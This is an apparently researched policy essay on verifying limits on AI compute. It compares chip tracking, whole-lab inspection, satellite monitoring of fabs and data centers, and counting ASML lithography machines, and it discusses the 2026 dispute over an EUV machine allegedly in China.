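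One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but objected that a secret project with 100,000 chips could be decisive if the rest of the world had given up its chips. The same project would gain little if everyone else had far more computing power and advanced AI. The reader answered that the hidden chips would wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. The objection is a good one against dismantling the whole supply chain, but it has much less force against a fab cap, which would leave millions of legal chips running.

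Alexander thinks the agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and a secret project using hidden chips could eventually catch up. He also expects better chips and algorithms to make a few scattered supercomputers enough for training. None of his reasons involves the small covert fabs that Koopmanschap and Barten foresee.

The plan's team worries more about politics than about cheating. In a comment on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one member estimates about a 10 percent chance that a covert project goes undetected and reaches AI at the level of top human experts before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the agreement dissolves or badly weakens by then. Such a high chance that the agreement fails makes Davidson's dry tinder objection more serious.

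Plan A also allows for limiting production if consumer chips become too numerous to track. Alexander reports its estimate that someone could train a frontier model by linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could do this secretly today. But if consumer chip production were on course to reach about twice its present level, governments might impose tradable quotas or require redesigned chips that cannot train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

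### Whole-lab inspection

Most of these proposals depend on new monitoring equipment. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) instead propose whole-lab inspection, which would start with American and Chinese inspectors working inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centers, and could read but not change internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use.

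The companies already collect most of this information to manage their own research. Inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most computing power, question the staff who run them, and use AI systems to help search the records. This would let governments set more specific rules than any chip count could support. For example, they could ban AI systems from conducting AI research on their own while letting companies improve a medical model.

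Inspectors inside known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere, so Choussat and Khoja also propose auditing the major chip suppliers. The suppliers would hand over detailed production and sales records, and inspectors would compare the totals with the chips in declared projects. Satellite images and electricity data would serve as an extra precaution.

Small errors in these records could matter. If 20 million chips exist, a 1 percent error leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. That is enough for 20 data centers of 10,000 chips each, which is about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. A state that controlled its chipmakers could also falsify the records, so auditors would have to compare them with what the fabs actually made.

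Choussat and Khoja reply to concerns about trade secrets by arguing that AI companies are already so vulnerable to spies that inspections would change little. This is their least convincing point, because a government may put up with leaks it cannot stop and still refuse to give a rival's inspectors access to everything. Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors learned how many weapons the other side had, whereas inspectors who read a company's code and work logs would learn how to build its AI.

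If a country refused inspections, Choussat and Khoja would turn to export controls, sabotage of key chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. They would therefore rely on the same concentrated supply chain that makes a production limit attractive.

### What tracking offers and what it requires

Tracking has two advantages over a production cap. It covers chips that already exist, which matters most if AI advances quickly. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* points out that policies on building fabs take effect over the next decade, not before 2028. Tracking also lets permitted uses continue and grow. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans on whole countries and let American companies sell more.

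Tracking chips and inspecting data centers would require governments to admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites and trust what they reported. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to calling Plan A's verification "trustless" because each side would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware and the bodies that settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

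The technology is another obstacle. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority of their methods needed years of research before use. A promising exception was a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade checks built into or attached to chips until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could begin sooner, but a state could defeat them by intimidating its staff.

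A cap on new fabs or lithography machines could avoid most of these requirements if outsiders could check it reliably. Nobody would need to read a company's code or rely on data a chip reports about itself.

Which approach is better depends largely on these factual questions:

- Can satellites identify a leading-edge fab, and can they do so more reliably than they find data centers?
- Do sales, parts and service records show how many advanced lithography machines are in use, and where?
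- Can a country make large numbers of advanced AI chips without ASML's EUV machines?
- How much would a production cap slow AI when millions of chips already exist, and how soon?
- How many existing chips could a state keep off a register?
- If a state refused inspections, would outside evidence be strong enough for its rivals to rely on?

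## What satellites can show about fabs and data centers

Analysts can find a leading-edge fab in satellite images more reliably than they can find most data centers, but they cannot tell from the outside how many AI chips the fab makes. By contrast, they can estimate a data center's computing power from the cooling equipment around it.

### What a fab looks like from above

American fabs with federal subsidies are the easiest to describe because the government publishes environmental reviews of them. *Draft Environmental Assessment Micron Boise*, from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the subsidy program, covers a four-story memory fab in Idaho. The fab's footprint is about 1.2 million square feet (11 hectares), including 600,000 square feet of cleanroom, the dust-free space that holds the machines. The plan also includes offices, a wafer-testing building and a central utility plant.

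Micron plans four more fabs of this size in Clay, New York. ConstructConnect, a construction data firm, reports that up to 4,200 people a day will work on the site at peak periods. Each of TSMC's three Arizona fabs will have about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab, according to GPEC, the economic development council for the Phoenix area. TSMC is also designing a plant there to recycle nearly all of the site's water.

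Fabs and data centers are large enough that their construction is easy to follow by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the stages an analyst can recognize at a data center: site clearing, layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then power and cooling equipment. A fab goes through much the same stages. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, can show the clearing of land and the first buildings.

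Early images rarely reveal what the building is for. That becomes clearer when the supporting plants appear, though other kinds of factory have many of the same ones:

| Outward sign | Purpose in a fab | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| Very large building with few windows | Holds the cleanroom, with air handling and pipes above and below it | Older-chip fabs, display factories, battery plants, warehouses |
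| Substation | Powers the machines and the air handling | Most heavy industry, data centers |
| Gas plant and storage tanks | Supplies nitrogen and other process gases | Older-chip fabs, display factories, chemical plants |
| Water purification and wastewater treatment | Provides very pure water for rinsing wafers and cleans it afterward | Older-chip fabs, display factories |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Keep the cleanroom at a steady temperature | All of these factories, data centers |
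| Exhaust scrubbers and stacks | Remove acid and solvent fumes | Older-chip fabs, display factories, some battery plants |

A battery plant needs dry air and solvent recovery but far less pure water, so the full combination of signs should distinguish a fab from one. Display factories are harder to rule out because they also deposit, pattern and etch thin films in cleanrooms, though on sheets of glass. A fab for older chips is the hardest to rule out because it has every sign in the table. These comparisons are based on how the plants work, and nobody appears to have published a test of how often analysts confuse them.

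Satellite imagery can show that a probable fab exists, where it is, how much ground it covers and how fast it is growing, but not its manufacturing process, the number or type of its machines, its wafer starts or its mix of products. At TSMC's Arizona site, for example, NIST lists one fab for 4- and 5-nanometer chips, a second for 3-nanometer chips and a third for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. An analyst knows which fab is which from announcements by TSMC and the US government, not from imagery.

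When a company keeps its process secret, outsiders have usually learned about it from people who knew of it or by examining the chips. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, cited people with knowledge of the matter who said that SMIC, China's leading maker of advanced logic chips, had used American machines to make a phone processor for Huawei. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its process again, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). Both discoveries came after the chips were in production. Taking chips apart also works best for phones, which anyone can buy, whereas a government could keep AI chips inside its own data centers.

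A fab can also gain capacity without any construction. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Intel Ocotillo* (2024) considers federal funding for buying and installing new machines at Intel's Arizona site, some of them in the existing Fab 42 building. Satellite images might show trucks and crates outside, but the building would look the same before and after.

### From floor area to wafer starts

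Because machines need space, floor area does set some limit on output. An analyst could estimate it like this:

wafer starts per month = machines × wafers per machine per hour × hours per month / machine steps per wafer

Take a logic fab with the same 600,000 square feet of cleanroom as Micron's in Boise, working all 720 hours of a 30-day month. The other inputs below are assumptions for illustration, and each of them varies by a factor of two:

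| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom area per machine, with aisles | 600 sq ft | 300 sq ft |
| Machines that fit | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wafers per machine per hour, on average | 15 | 30 |
| Machine steps per wafer | 1,200 | 600 |
| **Wafer starts per month** | **9,000** | **72,000** |

Three modest uncertainties together make the output estimate uncertain by a factor of eight. The real range is wider, because the analyst would have to guess the cleanroom area from the outer walls, and a finished building may hold no machines and produce nothing. Floor area is therefore useful mainly for setting an upper limit on output.

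Knowing more about the process would narrow the range, but imagery doesn't show the process, which also changes over time. NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* cites the growing number of steps per wafer in each new generation as one reason Micron needs 2.4 million square feet of cleanroom there. A fab that moved to a newer process in the same floor space would probably start fewer wafers, though each might carry more valuable chips.

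If each wafer yields 30 working AI processors and the fab makes nothing else, the low estimate gives 3.2 million processors a year and the high estimate gives 26 million, more than all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. High-bandwidth memory and packaging would keep actual production well below the high figure. Still, the range is too wide for any government to check a cap on wafer starts or chips this way. Governments could check a cap on floor area, which satellites measure well.

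### How outsiders learned about China's new fabs

The best-known case is a group of three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) recounts a 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei was building a production line there for 7-nanometer phone and AI processors. Satellite pictures from Planet Labs show a huge complex under construction since 2022, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. The pictures also show that the factories share a distinctive style and went up quickly.

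OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* cites several people familiar with the matter and reporters who visited the area, rather than the images, as evidence of Huawei's role. Verifying an agreement would also require both satellite images and other evidence. Satellite images could have revealed a probable fab two or more years before it opened, but a government that wanted to accuse Huawei of making AI chips there would have needed informants, intercepted messages or a sample of the product.

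Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, used satellite pictures in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* to show how close certain fabs are to each other. They were studying how Chinese chipmakers avoid American export controls. The controls depend partly on the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American technology. They traced the ownership of a network of firms that they believe Huawei controls, and found that many of the network's fabs were not on the list. One of these, Pengjin, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips. Another, Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC.

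They claim that the unlisted neighbor can import machines and pass them on. The pictures make this plausible, since moving a machine across a street is easy, but they don't show that anyone did it. The network has reportedly grown since. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a memory fab in Shenzhen that Huawei is said to be building with the memory maker SwaySure and the Chinese government. ChinaTechNews' *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) puts the alleged network at 11 fabs. Huawei denies that the network exists. The dispute is about who controls the fabs, and satellite pictures cannot show that.

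SMIC is the clearest example of how a rule can fail even when everyone can see the building. A wafer bridge, an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers automatically, connects two of its fabs. Patel and colleagues argue that for production purposes this makes them a single fab with one continuous cleanroom, but American rules treated them as two. One was on the Entity List because it worked on advanced logic for AI chips. The other officially ran only older processes, so it could import many machines that the first could not. A wafer could in principle cross the bridge for the steps that needed those machines and then come back.

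This was the position in October 2024, and American rules have changed repeatedly since the controls began. If an agreement capped fabs by listing individual buildings, a state could put an unrestricted fab beside a restricted one and link them. The cap would need to cover whole sites, along with any neighboring site close enough to share wafers or machines. Patel and colleagues would go further and treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because they assume nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. Governments would then count machines by country, which requires trade and service records.

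### Finding data centers

There are far more data centers than fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that can draw more than 10 megawatts. The range is a 70 percent confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low because their data missed many private and Chinese sites. The estimate must also be out of date by now. Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. 451 Research's *Data Center Knowledge Base* lists over 13,000 data centers, including smaller sites and those with no AI chips.

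Satellites can reliably detect data centers down to roughly 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main evidence for that limit is a classifier by Joshua Clymer, a program that tries to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in Clymer's sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

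Data centers become harder to identify below 10 megawatts because their cooling equipment looks more like that of other buildings. A 10-megawatt data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a fiftieth of the footprint of Micron's fab, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a large cooling plant stands out. At one megawatt, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At a tenth of a megawatt, the data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

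The classifier is weaker evidence than its perfect score suggests. The sample was small, and the program must avoid flagging other buildings as well as find every data center. If it searched a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms, about as many as there are real data centers above 10 megawatts. Analysts could check 1,000 buildings, but they would remain unsure about some.

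The FAS study casts more doubt on searching from scratch. It warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify unless the analyst already knows where they are, and that satellites are better at following construction at known sites. For example, it describes a 100-megawatt data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be nearing completion only in August.

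Photographs taken from an airplane in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. Satellites could have revealed the same thing, and a satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12 turbines there. Inspectors under an agreement could use this kind of check to compare a declaration with something anyone can count.

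Epoch AI has made the most thorough public search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that its catalog covered sites with 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, but that figure is out of date. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of global AI computing power. Its *Methodology* gives 46 percent as of December 3, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The first figure is a share of chips and the later two are shares of computing power, so they aren't strictly comparable, but coverage has clearly grown a great deal.

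Epoch AI finds most of its sites through company announcements, news, permits and other databases, then uses images to confirm and measure them, so its catalog doesn't show how well satellites would do alone. For instance, news reports placed some Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Researchers then looked for freshly cleared land in the county, found large buildings on it and matched them to an Amazon design they knew from Indiana. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits are often online. A country that published nothing would be much harder to search, though an intelligence agency would have better satellites and more staff than Epoch AI.

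Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its power capacity fairly accurately. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and calculates how much heat they can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available to them. Epoch AI reckons its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Larger errors occur when someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

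*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to examine a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia without the owner's help. The campus's three-story buildings were nearly identical, but those in the north had few cooling towers, so they probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. Four others had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Water vapor above one building and color distortions around moving fans suggested that some of the four were running.

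Cottier and Bye estimated that the operating buildings held 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. To convert megawatts to chips, they had to assume which Huawei processors were inside, based on estimates of Huawei's sales. The range spans a factor of four, which would be too wide to check a precise limit but narrow enough to expose a site ten times larger than its owner had declared. No comparable method exists for fabs, because their heat comes from machines and air handling that fabs making older chips also have.

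This method misses some data centers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects such designs to become less practical as chips run hotter. It also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of computing power.

### Which is easier to watch

Koopmanschap and Barten count only a handful of fabs worldwide that matter for frontier AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of large data centers. The number of fabs depends on the definition. TSMC's Arizona site could count as one fab or three, and a strict definition of "leading-edge" would exclude the 7-nanometer lines at SMIC and Huawei, even though they make AI chips. A useful watch list would include those lines and the main memory and packaging plants, so it might run to dozens of sites, all of which analysts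 could photograph every week.

| | Fabs for advanced AI chips | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful at the leading edge, perhaps dozens with older AI chip lines, memory and packaging | 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts in 2023, more today |
| Time from construction to operation | About three years or more | Just over one year to about 3.6 years, possibly under six months in a converted factory |
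| Look-alikes | Older-chip fabs, display factories | Warehouses, factories, cryptocurrency mines, data centers without AI chips |
| Violation most likely to go unseen | More AI chips, or different ones, from a known fab | A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or up to 100,000 with concealment |

Fabs give more lead time than data centers, but the advantage is modest. Construction Dive reports that Micron has moved the opening of its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030, with further fabs following until 2041. China builds faster, and the Guanlan complex took about three years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for large data centers, so the slowest take as long as a quickly built fab.

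The greater difference is that a state can convert an existing building into a data center. Patel and colleagues estimated that China could turn aluminum plants with multi-gigawatt power connections into data centers in less than six months. Because of this risk, Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter. Converting an ordinary factory into a leading-edge fab would be much harder, because the cleanroom, gas and water systems have to be built. Adding machines to a fab that already has these systems is quicker, and a fab cap is most vulnerable to this kind of expansion.

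Data centers can be confused with other facilities. Smelters and desalination plants draw similar amounts of power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be hard to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings by satellite, and data centers with AI chips from those without. Fewer facilities resemble fabs, and an inspector or informant could examine each doubtful one.

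Deliberate concealment makes both searches harder. Wasil and colleagues suggest infrared satellites, because a building hidden from view still gives off heat, but a state could also disguise the heat or put the building underground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Passing off a leading-edge fab as one for older chips would be easier than hiding it, since hiding it would mean disguising a much larger building and its gas, water and exhaust systems for years from rivals who knew what to look for.

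Satellites can check the number and size of fabs more reliably than they can check data centers, but they are less reliable for checking what fabs produce, and the possible violation is larger. If a known fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month secretly switched a tenth of them from phone processors to AI chips, it would look the same from above. At 30 working chips per wafer, it would make about a million extra AI chips a year, at least ten times as many as a hidden data center of 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold if each chip matched an H100.

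Running those chips would still require large amounts of power. A million H100-equivalents need about a gigawatt, which would take 100 data centers of 10 megawatts each, or one giant site with cooling equipment that satellites could measure. A state could avoid this by splitting the chips among a thousand one-megawatt sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings, but the connections between the chips would be slower and many more people would know about the sites.

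## Whether lithography machines can be counted through trade and service records

Satellites can't see the machines inside a fab, so anyone checking a tool cap has to use records from governments and from the companies that make, ship and repair the machines. For EUV machines, these records could support an exact count, but ASML holds the most useful records. Immersion DUV machines are more numerous and easier to lose track of.

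### The bookkeeping

The number of machines in use follows from a simple sum:

installed base now = installed base before + deliveries − retirements

| Term | Main sources | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Installed base before | ASML's fleet records, declarations by chipmakers | ASML's financial reports don't list machines by location |
| Deliveries | ASML's financial reports, customs data, export licenses | Public sales totals don't show where each machine went |
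| Retirements | ASML's service logs, chipmakers' own records | A machine that stops working leaves no trade record |

Deliveries are the best documented of the three. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026, ASML (2026) expected to ship about 65 standard EUV machines that year. ASML files its annual sales figures with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so falsifying them would be a serious offense.

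However, a machine that is sold is not always delivered. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought an EUV machine that is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*. An analyst who counted purchases would wrongly place one machine in China.

Customs data and export licenses can help show where machines went. Customs agencies publish the value of exports by country, but the international tariff code for chipmaking machines covers etching and deposition equipment as well as lithography. A license names the buyer and the destination, but it shows only that the Dutch government permitted the export. Someone still has to confirm that the machine arrived and stayed.

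TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) reports that a document ASML circulated among officials in Washington in 2026 listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that customers had decommissioned. ASML therefore has to account for 340 machines, few enough to track one by one.

The number of EUV machines in use is growing quickly. ASML plans to increase its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is investigating another 30 percent increase for 2028. With both increases, it could ship about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. If roughly 300 were in use at the start of 2026 and none were retired, about 560 would be in use by the end of 2028. An agreement that took two years to negotiate would therefore start with many more machines in use than there are today.

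Orders give outsiders some idea of future deliveries. At the end of 2025, ASML had €38.8 billion in unfilled orders, including €25.5 billion for EUV (ASML, 2026). At the average 2025 price of about €240 million, the EUV orders amount to roughly 105 machines. By July 2026, the company had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that ASML expected its planned capacity to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

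The backlog is less useful for predicting when any particular country will gain capacity. heise online's *Lithography systems* notes that ASML doesn't disclose delivery dates, and that more than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from a new production line. ASML also decides how much to publish, so an agreement that relied on its voluntary disclosures could lose them without anyone breaking a rule. In October 2025, ASML (2025) reported new orders of €5.4 billion for the quarter, including €3.6 billion for EUV. Its July 2026 results describe orders as extremely strong but give no figure.

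Upgrades are a bigger gap in the records. ASML credits the NXE:3800E with 230 wafers an hour, though its product pages give 220 for that machine, compared with 160 for its predecessor. Upgrading 100 of the older machines to 230 wafers an hour would add as much capacity as buying 44 more of them. Much of ASML's upgrade business is now software, which customers like because installing it takes little machine time. A software upgrade needs no shipment or customs declaration, so only ASML and the chipmaker would know about it.

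### The dispute over a machine in China

ASML circulated its fleet count because the US government suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the matter with ASML's leaders in private meetings that began in April 2026, which Bloomberg revealed on June 19. Accounts differ on how firmly he put it. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Lutnick told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, while TechSpot says he asked whether one could have reached the country.

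Several senior officials went further in anonymous interviews with Bloomberg, accusing ASML of bad faith and claiming to have evidence that it had exported EUV-related equipment to China, including special gear for transporting the machines. They refused to show the evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and did not claim to have proof of a complete machine in China. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any.

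ASML denied everything. It said that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for use in one. After the April meeting, it had prepared the document with the fleet count, under the title "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". The document makes two further claims:

- ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines.
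- Customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without ASML, because moving one requires special procedures.

Many people in the industry found the American suspicion hard to believe. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reported that some observers ridiculed it, given the machine's weight and the installation, calibration and service it needs. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times argued that ASML would be foolish to risk its export license and its Chinese business for one illegal sale. China provided 33 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025. The columnist suggested that American intelligence might have mistaken DUV equipment or EUV parts for a whole EUV machine, or that officials might have wanted to put pressure on ASML or prepare the public for tighter export controls. The columnist offers no evidence for any of these explanations.

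A fourth possibility is that the intelligence was about the prototype in Shenzhen that Reuters reported. Someone who picked up signs of an EUV machine running in China might assume ASML had built it. Even a complete count of ASML's machines would not include a Chinese-built one.

ASML has the better case on the public evidence. Its strongest point is that it constantly monitors a small fleet, so it would notice a missing machine. The customer would have to explain the loss, and the thief would have to move 180 tons of delicate equipment and keep it running without ASML's parts. But "impossible" is too strong, because some former ASML engineers now work on China's own machine and might be able to help install or repair a stolen one. The 26 decommissioned machines are the likeliest source of a leak because they no longer work, so ASML would not see a connection drop if one were taken. ASML's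 document places none of them in China, but the published accounts don't cover what happened to each one.

The wording of ASML's denial also leaves a small gap, because it refers to equipment for use in an EUV machine and does not clearly cover the alleged gear for moving one. TechSpot reports a broader denial, that ASML had shipped no EUV-specific equipment to China.

No evidence that settles the matter appears to have become public since June. Zafar (2026), in *ASML May Have Shipped Banned Machine To China Says US Government*, quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, complaining shortly before the Bloomberg report about repeated harmful rumors and insisting that the company followed every rule. The two governments have since moved on to arguing about a US bill that would restrict ASML's Chinese business. Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*,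 reported on November 26 that the Dutch trade minister had told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

The dispute shows why a count held by one company may not convince other governments. The United States is a Dutch ally with large intelligence agencies and great influence over ASML, yet its officials did not accept the company's word. A rival of the Netherlands would have even less reason to. Still, Bloomberg described ASML as having to prove a negative, which the company could come close to doing by showing where all 340 machines are. The published figures give only totals, but an independent auditor with a list of serial numbers and access to the fabs could have tested the American claim within months. An agreement could appoint such an auditor in advance.

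### What one missing machine could make

One machine out of 340 is an error of only 0.3 percent, but it could matter a great deal. The number of wafers it could help produce is:

wafers per month = exposures per hour × running hours per month / EUV exposures per wafer

Multiplying by the number of chips on each wafer and by the yield gives the number of working chips.

ASML's stated speeds are a poor guide to how fast its machines run in a fab. Speed depends on the dose, the energy of the light that falls on each square centimeter of photoresist. A higher dose can print a more reliable pattern but takes longer. In *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?* (June 2022), Patel complained that ASML's figures often assumed a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimeter, although fabs tended to use more. Patel had heard that Samsung used as much as 60 in production.

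Tripling the dose cuts the speed by less than two-thirds, because the machine also spends time loading, measuring and moving wafers. At 220 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. Suppose that at the lower dose, half of this time is exposure and half is handling. Doubling the dose then lengthens the total to about 25 seconds, or 147 wafers an hour. Tripling it gives 33 seconds, or 110 wafers an hour. Patel was writing about earlier models, so the gap between the stated and real speeds of newer machines may be smaller.

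The other inputs also vary. Machines stop for maintenance, and newer manufacturing processes tend to use EUV for more layers. Patel put the increase in process steps between the 5- and 3-nanometer generations at about 35 to 45 percent. The table assumes a large AI processor, of which about 60 fit on a wafer. Its inputs are illustrative:

| Input | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
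| Exposures per hour | 110 | 150 | 220 |
| Running hours in a 30-day month | 432 (60%) | 540 (75%) | 648 (90%) |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 25 | 18 | 12 |
| **Wafers per month** | **1,900** | **4,500** | **11,900** |
| Yield | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| **Working processors per year** | **0.7 million** | **2.1 million** | **6.8 million** |

Even the low estimate is five times the median estimate of the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. At the middle estimate, ten machines could print as many processors in a year as all the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted. A cap on machines therefore requires an exact count. At the middle estimate, one uncounted machine could make 200,000 processors in about five weeks, as many as a register of all AI chips would miss if it were off by 1 percent.

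A thief would find it very hard to reach these numbers. The machine would need a complete fab around it, with etching, deposition and DUV machines to match, and the finished processors would need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. With only one EUV machine, production would also stop whenever it broke down. A state that already made 7-nanometer chips in an advanced DUV fab would have the most use for a stolen machine, because it could save the machine for the few layers that are hardest to print by multi-patterning. If each wafer needed only four EUV exposures, the machine in the middle column could handle about 20,000 wafers a month.

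### Immersion DUV machines are harder to count

If an agreement also limited immersion DUV machines, to close the multi-patterning workaround, the count would be larger and less certain. ASML expects to ship twice as many immersion DUV machines as standard EUV machines in 2026. Its total DUV sales, which include simpler machines that use no water, were 374 machines in 2024 and 279 in 2025.

Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines, so inspectors would need the records of at least two companies in two countries. ASML is by far the larger, and Patel put its share of the market for lithography machines above 95 percent in 2022. A third supplier may appear if Chinese companies succeed in making their own machines.

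DUV machines also have a resale market. ASML sold 17 used lithography machines in the first half of 2026, alongside 153 new ones, and chipmakers and dealers resell others. A used machine may have had several owners over 20 years, and each sale could introduce errors into the records. Nobody has reported a comparable market in used EUV machines.

China has the largest disputed fleet. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 immersion machines operate there, worth more than $25 billion in total, or about $70 million each. The essay, by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues against new American restrictions.

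ASML's sales offer a rough check on the estimate of 350 machines. The company shipped about 130 immersion machines in 2025, and China accounted for around a third of its business that year. The share was higher in some quarters, and heise online's *Lithography systems* gives 42 percent of system sales for the third. If Chinese fabs took between 33 and 42 percent of the immersion machines, they received 43 to 55 that year. At that rate, accumulating 350 would take six to eight years. Chinese purchases rose sharply only as tighter export controls approached, so they were probably smaller in earlier years. The estimate has the right order of magnitude but may be high, and the true figure could easily differ by 100 machines.

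Trade statistics wouldn't show how many immersion machines are in China. Revenue from China includes both immersion machines and cheaper DUV models, and in customs data, the value of one EUV machine could also represent three or four immersion machines. The published count of EUV machines is exact if ASML is truthful, but the public estimate of immersion machines in China could be off by more than the number of EUV machines made in a year.

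Even a correct national total doesn't show which fab has each machine. This matters when rules allow a machine in one building but forbid it in the next, as American rules did with the fabs that Patel and colleagues studied. ASML could find out where each machine is, because its engineers visit the machines.

### What service visits reveal

A service engineer can read a machine's serial number, see which building it is in, check whether it is running and tell which parts have worn out. Regular visits therefore confirm which machines are still installed and reveal which have been retired or moved. Satellites can't detect any of this, and no other record covers all of it.

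Machines also send data to ASML between visits. The @lithos_graphein essay describes a stream of machine data that even the fabs running the immersion machines in China cannot see. If the data include the number of exposures, which seems likely, ASML could use them to estimate a fab's output. For example, if a fab's EUV machines made 900,000 exposures in a month and each wafer needed 18, the fab processed about 50,000 wafers. If it had declared 40,000 wafer starts, inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate.

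Counting lithography machines through trade and service records would fill the largest gap in satellite monitoring. It would not show which chips the machines were making, because a machine exposes phone processors and AI processors in the same way, and chipmakers guard their mask designs closely.

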